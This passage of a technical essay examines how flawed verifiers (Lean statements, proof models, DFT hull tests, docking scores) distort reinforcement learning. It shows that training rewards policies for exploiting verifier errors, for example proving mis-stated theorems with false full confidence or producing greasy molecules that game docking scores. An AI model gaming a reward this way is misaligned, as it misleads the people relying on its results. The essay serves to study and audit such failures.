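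The proportion is so high partly because misreadings make hard problems easy. Suppose 3 percent of the statements in a collection of open problems are too weak, and a prover solves 90 percent of the weak statements but only 2 percent of the faithful ones. Out of every 100 statements, it proves 2.7 weak ones and 1.9 faithful ones on average, so about 58 percent of its accepted proofs are of the wrong statement.

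### When failure is the warning

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean to formalize statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to some data will do on new data. People planned the proofs, and an AI agent filled in most of the details. Three target statements were false and still survived several rounds of the agent's own review:

- One bound needed control over how fast a certain count grows, which the hypotheses did not provide.
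- One claimed that at least one of several conditions always holds, but for some parameter values none does.
- One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for an integral. This works for a function that only falls, if the rectangle is as high as the function's starting value, but the function in question could also rise.

The agent could not finish the proofs. It kept leaving a placeholder where a proof should be and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites. The researchers then constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were wrong. They now treat a persistent failure to find a proof as a reason to recheck the statement.

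A capable prover can also find the counterexample itself. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system worked through several chapters of a Lean textbook by Tao and found four exercises that were false as written. But this warning works only for false statements. A statement that is too weak, like the Lean version of problem 480, is unusually easy to prove, so for an open research problem, a very short proof is a better warning sign than a failed proof.

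### Verified software and protocols

The same gap exists when a proof is about a program or a communication protocol. The formal statement then includes a model of the world in which the program runs.

WPA2 is a security standard for wireless networks. When a device joins a network, the two carry out a four-step exchange called a handshake, which confirms that both know the password and gives them a fresh key to encrypt their traffic. Researchers published a proof of the handshake's security in 2005. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that a device could install the same key more than once, which weakened the encryption. This did not contradict the proof, which showed that the key stays secret and that both sides are who they claim to be. The proof's model did not cover when a device installs the key, so it could not rule out a second installation. If a policy were trained to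 design protocols and rewarded for such a proof, a design with this weakness would earn the reward.

Also in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate on one service. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on false assumptions about how this code behaved. The other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

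The study is good evidence that verification works, since testing found no errors in the part that the proofs covered. It also shows that if a system is trained against a proof checker, we should expect errors outside what its proofs cover, because training removes the errors that a proof would catch but gives the system no incentive to avoid others.

### Confidence that tracks the verifier

A developer might hope that a policy would at least be unsure of its answers in doubtful cases. Some training methods ask a policy to state its confidence in each answer as a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and reward it for accurate confidence. A common choice is the squared-error score $-(q-r)^2$, where $r$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In training, $r$ is the verifier's verdict.

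Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. The expected score is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the score is highest when $q = p$. The policy learns to state the probability that the verifier accepts, and the probability that the answer is true enters only through $p$. If $t$ is the probability of truth and the verifier has error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ for answers of this kind, then

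$$p = t(1-\rho^-) + (1-t)\rho^+$$

| Case | Probability of truth | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Throws that hit 70 percent of the time, loose cable | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Throw at 20.4°, checker without air | 0 | 1 |
| Throw at 27.4°, checker without air | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut proof of problem 480, as an answer to Erdős | 0 | 1 |

The loose cable flips one verdict in ten at random, so the correction for known error rates recovers the true value in the first row: (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70. The correction fails in the other rows, where the errors are systematic.

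A standard calibration test would not reveal the problem. It groups answers by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of answers in each group that were right. If the same verifier decides which answers are right, a policy with $q = p$ passes perfectly.

Adding the score to the usual reward makes matters worse in one respect. If the policy earns $r - (q-r)^2$, the expected reward is

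$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The policy earns $p^2$ with its best choice of $q$. A serious attempt at a hard theorem earns 0.36 if it has a 60 percent chance of acceptance, while a shortcut through contradictory hypotheses is certain to pass and earns 1. The policy therefore learns to take the shortcut and to state full confidence in it.

Correct verdicts help only in proportion to their share of the total. If a perfect verifier scores a random tenth of the answers, the learned confidence for a wrong answer that the usual verifier always accepts falls from 1 to 0.9. These results describe the policy that maximizes the reward. A real policy may not reach that maximum and may keep some uncertainty from its earlier training, but each further training step rewards it for reducing that uncertainty.

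### How much a proof leaves to review

Defenders of formal proof can reply that Lean still reduces how much a reader has to check. The reader needs to check only the statement, which is usually short, instead of the whole argument.

The reply is strong for a single important theorem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, and nobody has to read those lines to trust them. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized two research papers on Erdős problems. The system proved 258 lemmas and theorems, but a reader has to compare only seven main theorems with the text to know what the papers established.

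Formalization also corrects mistakes. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that a proof drafted by ChatGPT depended on a rule for pairing objects that sometimes gave two objects the same partner. While writing the Lean proof, Aristotle replaced the rule with one that worked. The mathematicians noticed the mistake only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out how Aristotle had fixed it.

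The statement is most trustworthy if other people wrote and examined it before anyone had a proof, because they had no proof to make easier by changing the statement. An AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, appeared in July 2026. The *Formal Conjectures* collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof that used that statement confirmed the result. OpenAI also used the collection's statement, with only technical changes, for its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

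But a short statement can still be hard to review. The error in problem 480 is one wrong letter. A statement also relies on definitions elsewhere, and *Formal Conjectures* needs 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Lean's main mathematical library lacks. Someone reading a theorem about polynomials with odd coefficients would have to open the definition to see that no polynomial satisfies it.

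Even auditors make mistakes about short statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a theorem about linear maps because its Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The textbook states this condition, so the translation is incomplete. But the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard library uses, implies that every subspace has a complement.

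Training makes review harder because it uses far more statements than experts can read. Developers can ask a language model to compare each statement with its question, but such judges can be lenient. Ospanov and colleagues used one to check the output of Herald, a model that translates problems into Lean, on the miniF2F test problems. The judge approved a translation for 97.5 percent of the problems, while human experts approved one for 62.7 percent. With a better translation model, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent. The judge's approval rate hardly changed between the two models, although the experts found that Herald failed on about four times as many problems.

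## Scientific models as verifiers: crystals and drug molecules

Lean applies its logic exactly, so a wrong verdict usually comes from an error in the formal statement. In chemistry, the verifier's calculation is also approximate, and it often relies on several approximations in sequence. To judge a proposed crystal, a neural network may estimate the result of a quantum calculation, which itself estimates the crystal's energy at absolute zero. Developers then treat that energy as a sign of whether a laboratory could make the crystal. Comparing the neural network with the quantum calculation can reveal errors only in the network's estimate.

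### Density functional theory and the convex hull

The quantum calculation is usually density functional theory, or DFT. A crystal's energy depends on how all its electrons interact, which is far too complicated to compute exactly. DFT works instead with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. One term in the energy has no known exact formula, so researchers choose an approximation for it, and their choice can change whether a compound is predicted to be stable. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports three compounds that one approximation placed on the convex hull and another placed 23 to 28 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom above it.

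The verdict also depends on the hull, the line through the most stable known competitors. Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. A generator proposes A₃B, and DFT calculates its energy as −0.23 eV per atom. The same four atoms could instead exist as two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of (2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.40))/4 = −0.20 eV per atom. The candidate's energy is 0.03 eV per atom lower than this mixture's, so the test predicts that it is stable.

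Now suppose a compound A₂B with an energy of −0.36 also exists. One atom of A and one unit of A₂B again contain the same four atoms, and their average energy is 3 × (−0.36)/4 = −0.27.

| Competitors on the list | Energy of the best mixture | Energy of A₃B | Position of A₃B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, AB, B | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.03 below the hull |
| A, A₂B, AB, B | −0.27 | −0.23 | 0.04 above the hull |

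If nobody has discovered or calculated A₂B, the test wrongly predicts that A₃B is stable, even with perfect energies.

The usual test also leaves out temperature. A heated material tends toward the lowest free energy, $E - TS$, where $T$ is the temperature and $S$ the entropy, which grows with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. The hull is based only on $E$. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, lists 21 forms of silica within 0.01 eV of the hull. Cristobalite, a common form that crystallizes at high temperature, is not one of them.

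Entropy matters most when elements can mix. A database entry assigns one element to each site in the crystal, but in a real crystal two elements often share a set of sites at random. If they share it equally, mixing lowers the free energy by

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

per shared site, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is 76 meV. The fully ordered crystal then has a lower free energy than the random one only if ordering lowers its energy by more than that.

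The third omission is the synthesis route. Antropov, Pradhan and Belashchenko (2026), in *Reliability of AI/ML Computational Searches for Magnetic Materials*, examined Fe₃CoB₂, a predicted compound in which iron and cobalt occupy separate sites. This ordering lowers the energy by only about 5 meV per iron or cobalt atom, so the ordered form is favoured only below about 118 kelvin. The alloy melts near 1,500 kelvin, and atoms in a solid rearrange at a useful rate only above roughly half to two thirds of the melting temperature. Heat treatment therefore cannot produce the ordered compound. Antropov and colleagues also searched a database for strong magnets without rare-earth elements and found twelve ordered candidates, but none remained a candidate when they included mixing in the calculation.

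A compound that the test rejects can also last if it changes into a more stable form very slowly. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but its atoms rearrange too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Thirty-four predicted compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues tested how well the hull predicts what a laboratory can make. They chose 34 three-element compounds from public databases, all on or near at least one hull, and melted the elements of each together with an electric arc. They identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which reveals the arrangement of atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays.

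| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another crystal with mixed elements | 1 |
| Several other materials | 11 |
| Something unidentified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered products were already known. The experiment produced three new materials by the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound whose composition nobody had reported.

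Many of the failures occurred because different elements mixed on the same site. For each composition, the researchers used a separate model to estimate the probability of this mixing. None of the 14 compounds with an estimate above one half clearly formed as predicted, and the researchers classed nine of them as the disordered version. Three of those nine are uncertain. In two, the predicted and disordered structures would differ only in how iron and cobalt are arranged. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically, so the researchers could not tell from the measurement which structure had formed. The third was equally ambiguous for other reasons.

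Mixing does not explain why eleven samples separated into several materials. A missing competitor, errors in the energies, or the effects of temperature could be responsible. The databases are also inconsistent for 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one, with each of the 14 below the hull in one database and above it in another.

Eleven of the 34 had a low probability of mixing, lay below the hull in one particular database, and passed a calculation of whether small vibrations would break up the structure. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the researchers found this combination of criteria by looking at the same 34 results, so it will probably do worse on new compounds, just as the best simulated score tends to be too high. A compound that fails to form in an arc melter might still form by another method.

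An earlier experiment was much more successful. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and colleagues attempted 16 unreported compounds and made 15 of them in the predicted ordered structure. All 16 came from one chemical family, with three elements in equal amounts and 18 outer electrons per formula unit, where chemists have a good sense of what is stable. Gautier's team calculated the hulls themselves and added hypothetical competitors modelled on known compounds. Their six purest products lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, a margin that can tolerate considerable error and is about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in the newer experiment.

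Careful hulls were not enough. Another group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides and made none of its 15 candidates. The reliability of the hull test seems to depend on the chemistry and the margin, and a score based only on energy above the hull does not show whether the test is reliable for a given candidate.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known experiment of this kind had a much higher success rate, though what the rate meant was later disputed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, where robots prepare and heat powders while software plans the experiments and interprets the results. The paper reported that the lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project and were cross-checked against a database from Google DeepMind.

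Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They judged that about two thirds were more likely known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that most of the rest had already been reported. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, other groups reached similar conclusions.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues lowered the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "novel" meant new to the platform that made the predictions. They still count partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

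The corrected figure therefore cannot be compared with the results from the arc melter. It measures how often the laboratory produced the target or something close to it, while Leeman counted the materials the laboratory discovered and found none. Leeman's standard is the relevant one for a verifier meant to find new ordered crystals.

The dispute also concerns how to audit a verifier. If software compares a diffraction pattern only with ordered structures, it may match a disordered crystal to the ordered one it most resembles. The audit then confirms the hull test's mistake, because both leave out disordered structures. Di Gianluca and colleagues avoided this by fitting both ordered and disordered structures to their data.

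Novelty is also hard to check. Prein and colleagues selected candidates with a model trained on data about which compounds laboratories have made, and matched the target structure in seven of 16 samples. They then discovered that many of their successes were already known. They had missed this partly because the Materials Project had wrongly labelled some existing compounds as theoretical.

### Compounds that the cutoff rejects

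To avoid rejecting too many compounds, developers often accept anything up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad, 2025) applied this cutoff to 44,541 compounds that laboratories had already made. The cutoff rejected 7,132 of them, or 16 percent.

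These are false negatives if the question is whether anyone can make the compound. Some, like diamond, may be less stable than competing phases but slow to change into them, and others may need unusual conditions. In some cases the calculated energy may be wrong.

The cutoff also accepted 49,938 of 84,932 compounds with no recorded synthesis. Nobody knows how many of these are false positives, since laboratories have never tried most of them. Raising the cutoff recovers some of the 7,132 but also accepts more compounds that may not exist. No cutoff can fix both problems, because energy above the hull leaves out much of what separates the two groups.

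### From filtering to training

All of these studies filtered a list of existing candidates, and most used energy above the hull as the filter. A bad filter wastes experiments and misses compounds, but it leaves the list unchanged, so a researcher can go back to it with a better test. Using energy above the hull as the reward for a generator, by contrast, changes what the generator proposes.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, trained a generator called CrystalFormer, which writes a crystal as a sequence of symbols for its symmetry, elements and dimensions. DFT would have been too slow, so they calculated the reward with Orb, a neural network that predicts energies. The reward $r(x)$ for a crystal $x$ is minus its energy above the hull, and a penalty limits drift from the original generator. With this objective, the best possible policy is

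$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{Z}\, e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original generator, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the penalty.

According to the formula, if Orb's energy for a crystal is too low by $\delta$, the optimal policy produces that crystal $e^{\delta/\tau}$ times as often as it should, relative to crystals with correct energies. An error of 0.1 eV per atom gives a factor of 2.7, and 0.3 gives a factor of 20. If Orb's energy is 0.2 eV per atom too high, the crystal appears about a seventh as often as it should. The penalty keeps the crystal from disappearing altogether, whereas the rejected legal answers do disappear in the idealized equation, which has no penalty.

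This training raised the share of the generator's crystals that were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, by Orb's energies, from 44.7 to 73.4 percent. Orb provided both the reward and the score, so part of the gain could come from crystals whose energy it underestimates. The share of crystals that were stable by Orb's energies, different from each other, and absent from the training data rose less, from 15.3 to 21.6 percent.

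Cao and Wang ran DFT in a second experiment, on electrical insulators. Two neural networks predicted a crystal's band gap and dielectric constant, and the reward was the product of the two predictions. Training raised the reward mainly by increasing the band gap. Cao and Wang suspect that the dielectric network had been trained on too few materials with high dielectric constants to predict high values. If so, this weakness in the reward model influenced which kind of material the generator learned to make.

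They then generated 1,000 crystals, removed those that Orb rated unstable, and ran DFT on the 50 with the highest predicted product. They list 26 materials that DFT also placed within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, so Orb and DFT probably disagreed about many of the others. Only two of the 26 were absent from the generator's original training data. The predicted band gaps of the 26 agreed well with DFT, but the version of DFT behind the predictions is known to underestimate band gaps, so this agreement does not establish the real values. Cao and Wang warn that faulty rewards will favour structures that fail in the laboratory, or even in DFT.

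The gap can be wide even without reinforcement learning. *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier language-model generators whose crystals were stable 50 percent of the time according to a neural network, but only 11 percent according to DFT. CrystalGym itself uses DFT to calculate the reward, for properties such as density and stiffness. To limit the computation, it includes only cubic crystals with four to eight atoms in the repeating unit, and none of the training methods tested solved every task. Using DFT removes the neural network's errors but not those of DFT. It also makes false negatives possible, because a crystal gets a penalty whenever the calculation fails for technical reasons.

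### Docking scores and greasy molecules

To estimate how tightly a small molecule would bind to a protein, drug designers use a docking program, which tries many positions for the molecule in a pocket of the protein and scores how well it fits. The score adds up contributions from pairs of nearby atoms, so a larger molecule can score better just by having more atoms.

In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) trained a generator called Saturn on docking scores alone. After 10,000 docking calculations, its best scores were about as good as those other methods had reached with up to 400,000. But its best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, so they would dissolve poorly in water and tend to stick to many proteins. Guo and Schwaller call them "not meaningful molecules". They ran this test only once,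 to illustrate the problem, but the other methods had produced similar molecules.

They then added other goals to the reward. One version multiplied the docking score by the output of a program that searches for a way to synthesize the molecule. Another also included two standard measures of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The results are averages over ten runs of 1,000 calculations each, for molecules that passed a fixed docking threshold.

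| Reward | Distinct molecules per run | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness (0 to 1) | With a synthesis route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking and synthesis route | 49 | 442 | 0.36 | 84% |
| Same, plus drug-likeness and ease of synthesis | 4 | 368 | 0.70 | 91% |

The extra goals made the molecules lighter and more drug-like, but far fewer passed the threshold. Many of the high docking scores had apparently depended on the features that these goals penalized. The extra goals keep the generator away from one region where the docking calculation is known to be wrong, without making the calculation more accurate.

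Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (October 2026) used their benchmark, *PMO-Dock*, to test how well such limits work. Its 25 docking tasks set required levels of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. They ran four methods, including Saturn, and saw no implausible structures when they inspected molecules by hand. They then checked the docked positions of the 1,335 highest-scoring molecules for physical faults, such as overlapping atoms. Only 55.7 percent passed every check, compared with 77.3 percent of 308 known binding molecules docked with the same program.

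The limits seem to have removed the obvious exploit, but many top scores still depend on impossible positions. The comparison with known molecules probably overstates the difference, because each known molecule was docked back into a protein structure measured with that molecule in place. The lowest pass rate, 42.9 percent, was on tasks that reward a molecule for docking well in one pocket and badly in another. Nobody made these molecules and measured whether they bind.

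### Three reward models with nearly equal gains

Training on an approximate physical model can also work well. In *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to predict transition states. A transition state is the high-energy arrangement that atoms pass through as a reaction turns one set of molecules into another. In this arrangement the forces on the atoms are zero, and the energy falls along exactly one line and rises in every other direction. Chemists need the transition state to calculate how fast the reaction runs.

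Li and colleagues first trained the generator, Trèfle, on transition states located with DFT. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for structures with small forces, the right curvature, and a plausible energy and position between the starting and final molecules. They ran this stage separately with each of three reward models: the simplified quantum calculation g-xTB and the neural networks MACE-OMol and UMA. They used DFT to evaluate each trained generator on 200 new reactions.

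| Measure under DFT | Reduction after training, across the three reward models |
|---|---|
| Error in the energy of the predicted transition state | 57–58% |
| Remaining forces on the atoms | 41% |
| Steps needed to refine the prediction | 33–35% |

The gains were nearly the same with all three models, although the models differ in accuracy and in the computation they require. In a harder test with g-xTB as the reward model, Li and colleagues made 1,700 attempts at 85 reactions that were absent from the training data. They refined each prediction with DFT and traced the reaction path down both sides of the transition state to see which molecules it connected.

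| Result of the attempt | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transition state of the intended reaction | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| Refinement failed | 25.8% | 5.0% |
| Wrong curvature | 26.1% | 22.7% |
| Transition state of another reaction | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| Other errors | 2.5% | 4.2% |

The approximate reward did so little harm mainly because a correct answer earns nearly the highest possible reward. Forces cannot fall below zero, and at a true transition state they are zero, or close to it if the reward model is slightly off. A docking score has no such limit, so a generator can keep raising it long after the molecules have stopped being useful.

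The generator also started close to the right answers. Even before reinforcement learning, DFT could refine its prediction for 194 of the 200 reactions. Li and colleagues had compared seven possible reward models with DFT on structures near transition states, including 12,000 produced by the generator, and picked three of the best. So they knew how accurate the models were in the region where training would use them. The trainer compared only predictions for the same reaction, so an error that shifted them all by the same amount cancelled out.

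Finally, the predictions are starting points for a DFT calculation that corrects small errors. A generator's new crystals don't get this correction if they go straight to synthesis in a furnace.

The reward did not include tracing the path down from the transition state, and the share of attempts that ended at another reaction's transition state did not fall. These mistakes did fall from 39 to 26 percent of the transition states found, because more attempts now reached a proper transition state. The largest improvement was a drop in failed refinements, which small forces help to prevent.

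### Whether agreement shows that the models are right

Three different reward models led to the same result, which is good evidence that the gains did not depend on a peculiarity of any one of them. It is weaker evidence that the models are right. Suppose each model's error consists of a part $s$ that all of them share and a part $u$ of its own. If both parts are independent and average to zero, the average of $M$ models has an expected squared error of

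$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{M}$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_u$ are the typical sizes of the two parts. The disagreement among the models depends only on $\sigma_u$. With a shared error of 30 meV and individual errors of 10, three models differ from one another by about 10 meV, while their average is typically off by about 30.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since all three of their reward models approximate the same behaviour of electrons. The DFT evaluation is a stronger check because the reward did not come from DFT. But the generator had first learned from transition states computed with DFT, so an error in DFT would go unnoticed. This matters little for their purpose, because users would refine the predictions with DFT anyway.

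The docking benchmark offers weaker support. Simonyan and colleagues rescored their molecules with a second program, AutoDock Vina, and the two sets of scores mostly agreed closely. They conclude that the methods had not merely exploited quirks of the first program, QuickVina. However, QuickVina is a faster version of AutoDock Vina and uses the same kind of scoring formula. If that formula favours greasy molecules, both programs will.

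Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Antropov and colleagues suggest using the spread of predictions from separately built models to find materials about which the training data contain too little information. They warn that agreement is not enough, because models trained on the same database can inherit the same errors. Agreement was misleading in one case from the arc-melting experiment. All three databases place the ordered compound Sc₂Pd₅Au below the hull, by 10 to 35 meV per atom, but when Di Gianluca and colleagues melted the elements together, they got a crystal in which palladium and gold share the same sites.

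## How to test a verifier's assumptions

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. This distinction helps explain how careful calculations, like those for Sc₂Pd₅Au, can agree and still be wrong. The throwing checker would pass verification because it computes flight without air exactly, but it would fail validation for long throws.

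### What engineers require of a simulation

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew partly out of the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. Among other things, a team that adopts it has to:

- record the model's assumptions, the reasons for them and their consequences for the intended use
- verify and validate the model, and record the range of inputs over which each check succeeded
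- stay within those ranges, or attach a warning to the results that names the limit exceeded, the size of the excess and the likely consequences

NASA also grades the evidence for validation from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires some important results to match measurements from a representative system. Level 3 requires test points that cover a significant part of the real system's operating range, and level 4 requires them to cover all of it. A throwing checker tested only at 10 metres per second could not get past level 2, however many throws the team measured. The standard sets no minimum level, but the team must report the one it reached.

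Developers could apply most of this to a verifier, but the warning would need a different form. NASA's warning goes to a person about to make a decision, whereas a training program receives only a number and can't distinguish a reward of 1 for a throw outside the tested range from any other reward of 1.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards that go into more detail about the comparison with measurements. In the one for fluid flow and heat transfer, the team subtracts the measured value $D$ from the simulated value $S$ and combines the uncertainties from the numerical method, the inputs and the measurement:

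$$E = S - D, \qquad u = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

The model's error probably lies in an interval around $E$ whose width depends on $u$. For the throw at 20.4 degrees, the checker computes 60 metres and the ball lands at 48, so $E$ is 12 metres. Suppose the tape measurement is uncertain by 0.5 metres, and small errors in speed and angle shift the computed distance by 1 metre. Then $u$ is about 1.1 metres, and the interval $E \pm 2u$ runs from 9.8 to 14.2 metres. This interval is well above zero, so measurement error cannot plausibly explain the difference.

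Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that this procedure estimates an error at one tested point and doesn't determine whether the model passes or fails, so the developer still has to decide whether 12 metres is acceptable. ASME (2026) describes a standard for medical devices in which the required evidence depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Training against a verifier relies completely on the verifier's model, since the reward has no other source.

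ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) distinguishes the inputs a team has tested a model on from the inputs it intends to use the model for. Predictions outside the tested inputs are extrapolations. The intended use of a bridge or engine model is fairly stable, but a policy in training changes the mix of responses that the verifier judges. A verifier whose tested inputs covered its intended use at the start of training may therefore be extrapolating by the end.

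### Model discrepancy

When a model disagrees with measurements, an obvious repair is to adjust its constants until it fits. In O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a simple machine shows why this can go wrong. Ideally, its output is $\beta x$, where $x$ is the effort put in and the true value of $\beta$ is 0.65. Friction and other losses reduce the real output to

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

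Suppose an engineer leaves out the losses and fits $\beta$ to measurements. As the engineer collects more data for efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate converges to 0.565, which is wrong, and the engineer becomes more certain of it.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed adding a term for the model's own error. In O'Hagan's notation, each measurement $z_i$ becomes

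$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the model with constants $\theta$, $\varepsilon_i$ is random measurement error, and $\delta$ is the discrepancy, an unknown function that the engineer estimates along with the constants. Kennedy and O'Hagan demonstrated the method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

The discrepancy term makes predictions more accurate within the range of the data, but it doesn't recover the true constants. For any value of $\theta$, some $\delta$ fits reality perfectly, namely $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \eta(x,\theta)$. Two explanations of the simple machine fit equally well:

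| Effort | Real output | Prediction and discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Prediction and discrepancy if β = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 − 0.118 | 1.130 + 0.052 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 − 0.433 | 2.260 − 0.093 |

The engineer needs knowledge about the discrepancy to decide between them, no matter how many measurements are available. If the engineer knows that losses are negligible at very low effort, so that $\delta$ starts at zero with zero slope, then $\beta$ must equal the slope of the real output at zero, which is 0.65. O'Hagan used assumptions of this kind and concluded that better prior knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of finding the right constants. Predicting beyond the measured range requires still more knowledge, because the data contain no information about the discrepancy there.

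The same example suggests an easy test for a wrong model, which is to fit a constant separately on different ranges of the data and compare the results. O'Hagan's estimate of $\beta$ is 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. A real constant should not change like this. If a developer fitted gravity to the throws, the slow ones would give about 10.1 metres per second squared and the 60-metre throw would give 12.3. The developer could tell from this drift that the physics is wrong, but not what is missing. The test would miss an error of the same proportion everywhere, because the estimates would not drift.

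### Assumptions and the cases that break them

A written list of assumptions is most useful if each entry comes with a case that would break it. For the throwing checker, a list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Case that breaks it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No air | A throw at 30 m/s | The ball lands at 48 m instead of 60 |
| The ground is level | A target 5 m lower, without air | The ball lands at 71 m instead of 60 |
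| Nothing is in the way | A hall with a 30 m roof | The high throw hits the roof |
| Gravity is constant | None within throwing distance | None |

The last row belongs on the list because it tells a reviewer that someone considered the assumption and why it is harmless.

People can't list assumptions they haven't noticed, but writing the model in a formal language exposes some of them. When Zhang and colleagues formalized statistical learning theory in Lean, they had to supply conditions and proof steps that standard textbooks leave out. The work took about 500 hours of supervised development. Lean requires its users to state every assumption that a proof relies on, but it can't detect that a model omits something important about the domain, such as air in a theory of flight.

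The next step is to test the verifier on responses whose true verdict is known, some right and some wrong, on both sides of the suspected limit. If drag shortens a throw by a fifth at 30 metres per second and the loss grows with the square of the speed, the error for a throw at 20.4 degrees passes the 5-metre tolerance at about 24 metres per second. A tester would then choose speeds just below and above this:

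| Speed | Target | Angle | Real landing point | True verdict | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m/s | 32.3 m | 20.4° | 28.8 m | hit | accepts |
| 22 m/s | 32.3 m | 23.6° | 32.3 m | hit | accepts |
| 26 m/s | 45.1 m | 20.4° | 38.3 m | miss | accepts |
| 26 m/s | 45.1 m | 25.2° | 45.1 m | hit | rejects |

Four throws are enough to show both kinds of error and roughly where they start, while a thousand throws at 10 metres per second would have shown neither. In law, the corresponding cases for a home sale would include profits just above and below $250,000, and a surviving spouse who sells 23 or 25 months after the death. Such tests work only for limits that someone already suspects, and they need a source of correct verdicts that doesn't rely on the verifier's model.

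### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks whether it does. This works without a known correct output. Xin applied the method to programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key. If the key is 1/2 and the program accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5", the rejection must be wrong, and no expert is needed to judge it.

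The September 2026 audit used 43 rewriting rules on 4,990 answers. Some rules preserved the meaning and others changed it. Xin scored each program only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle:

| Program | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-step check: text, number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
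| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

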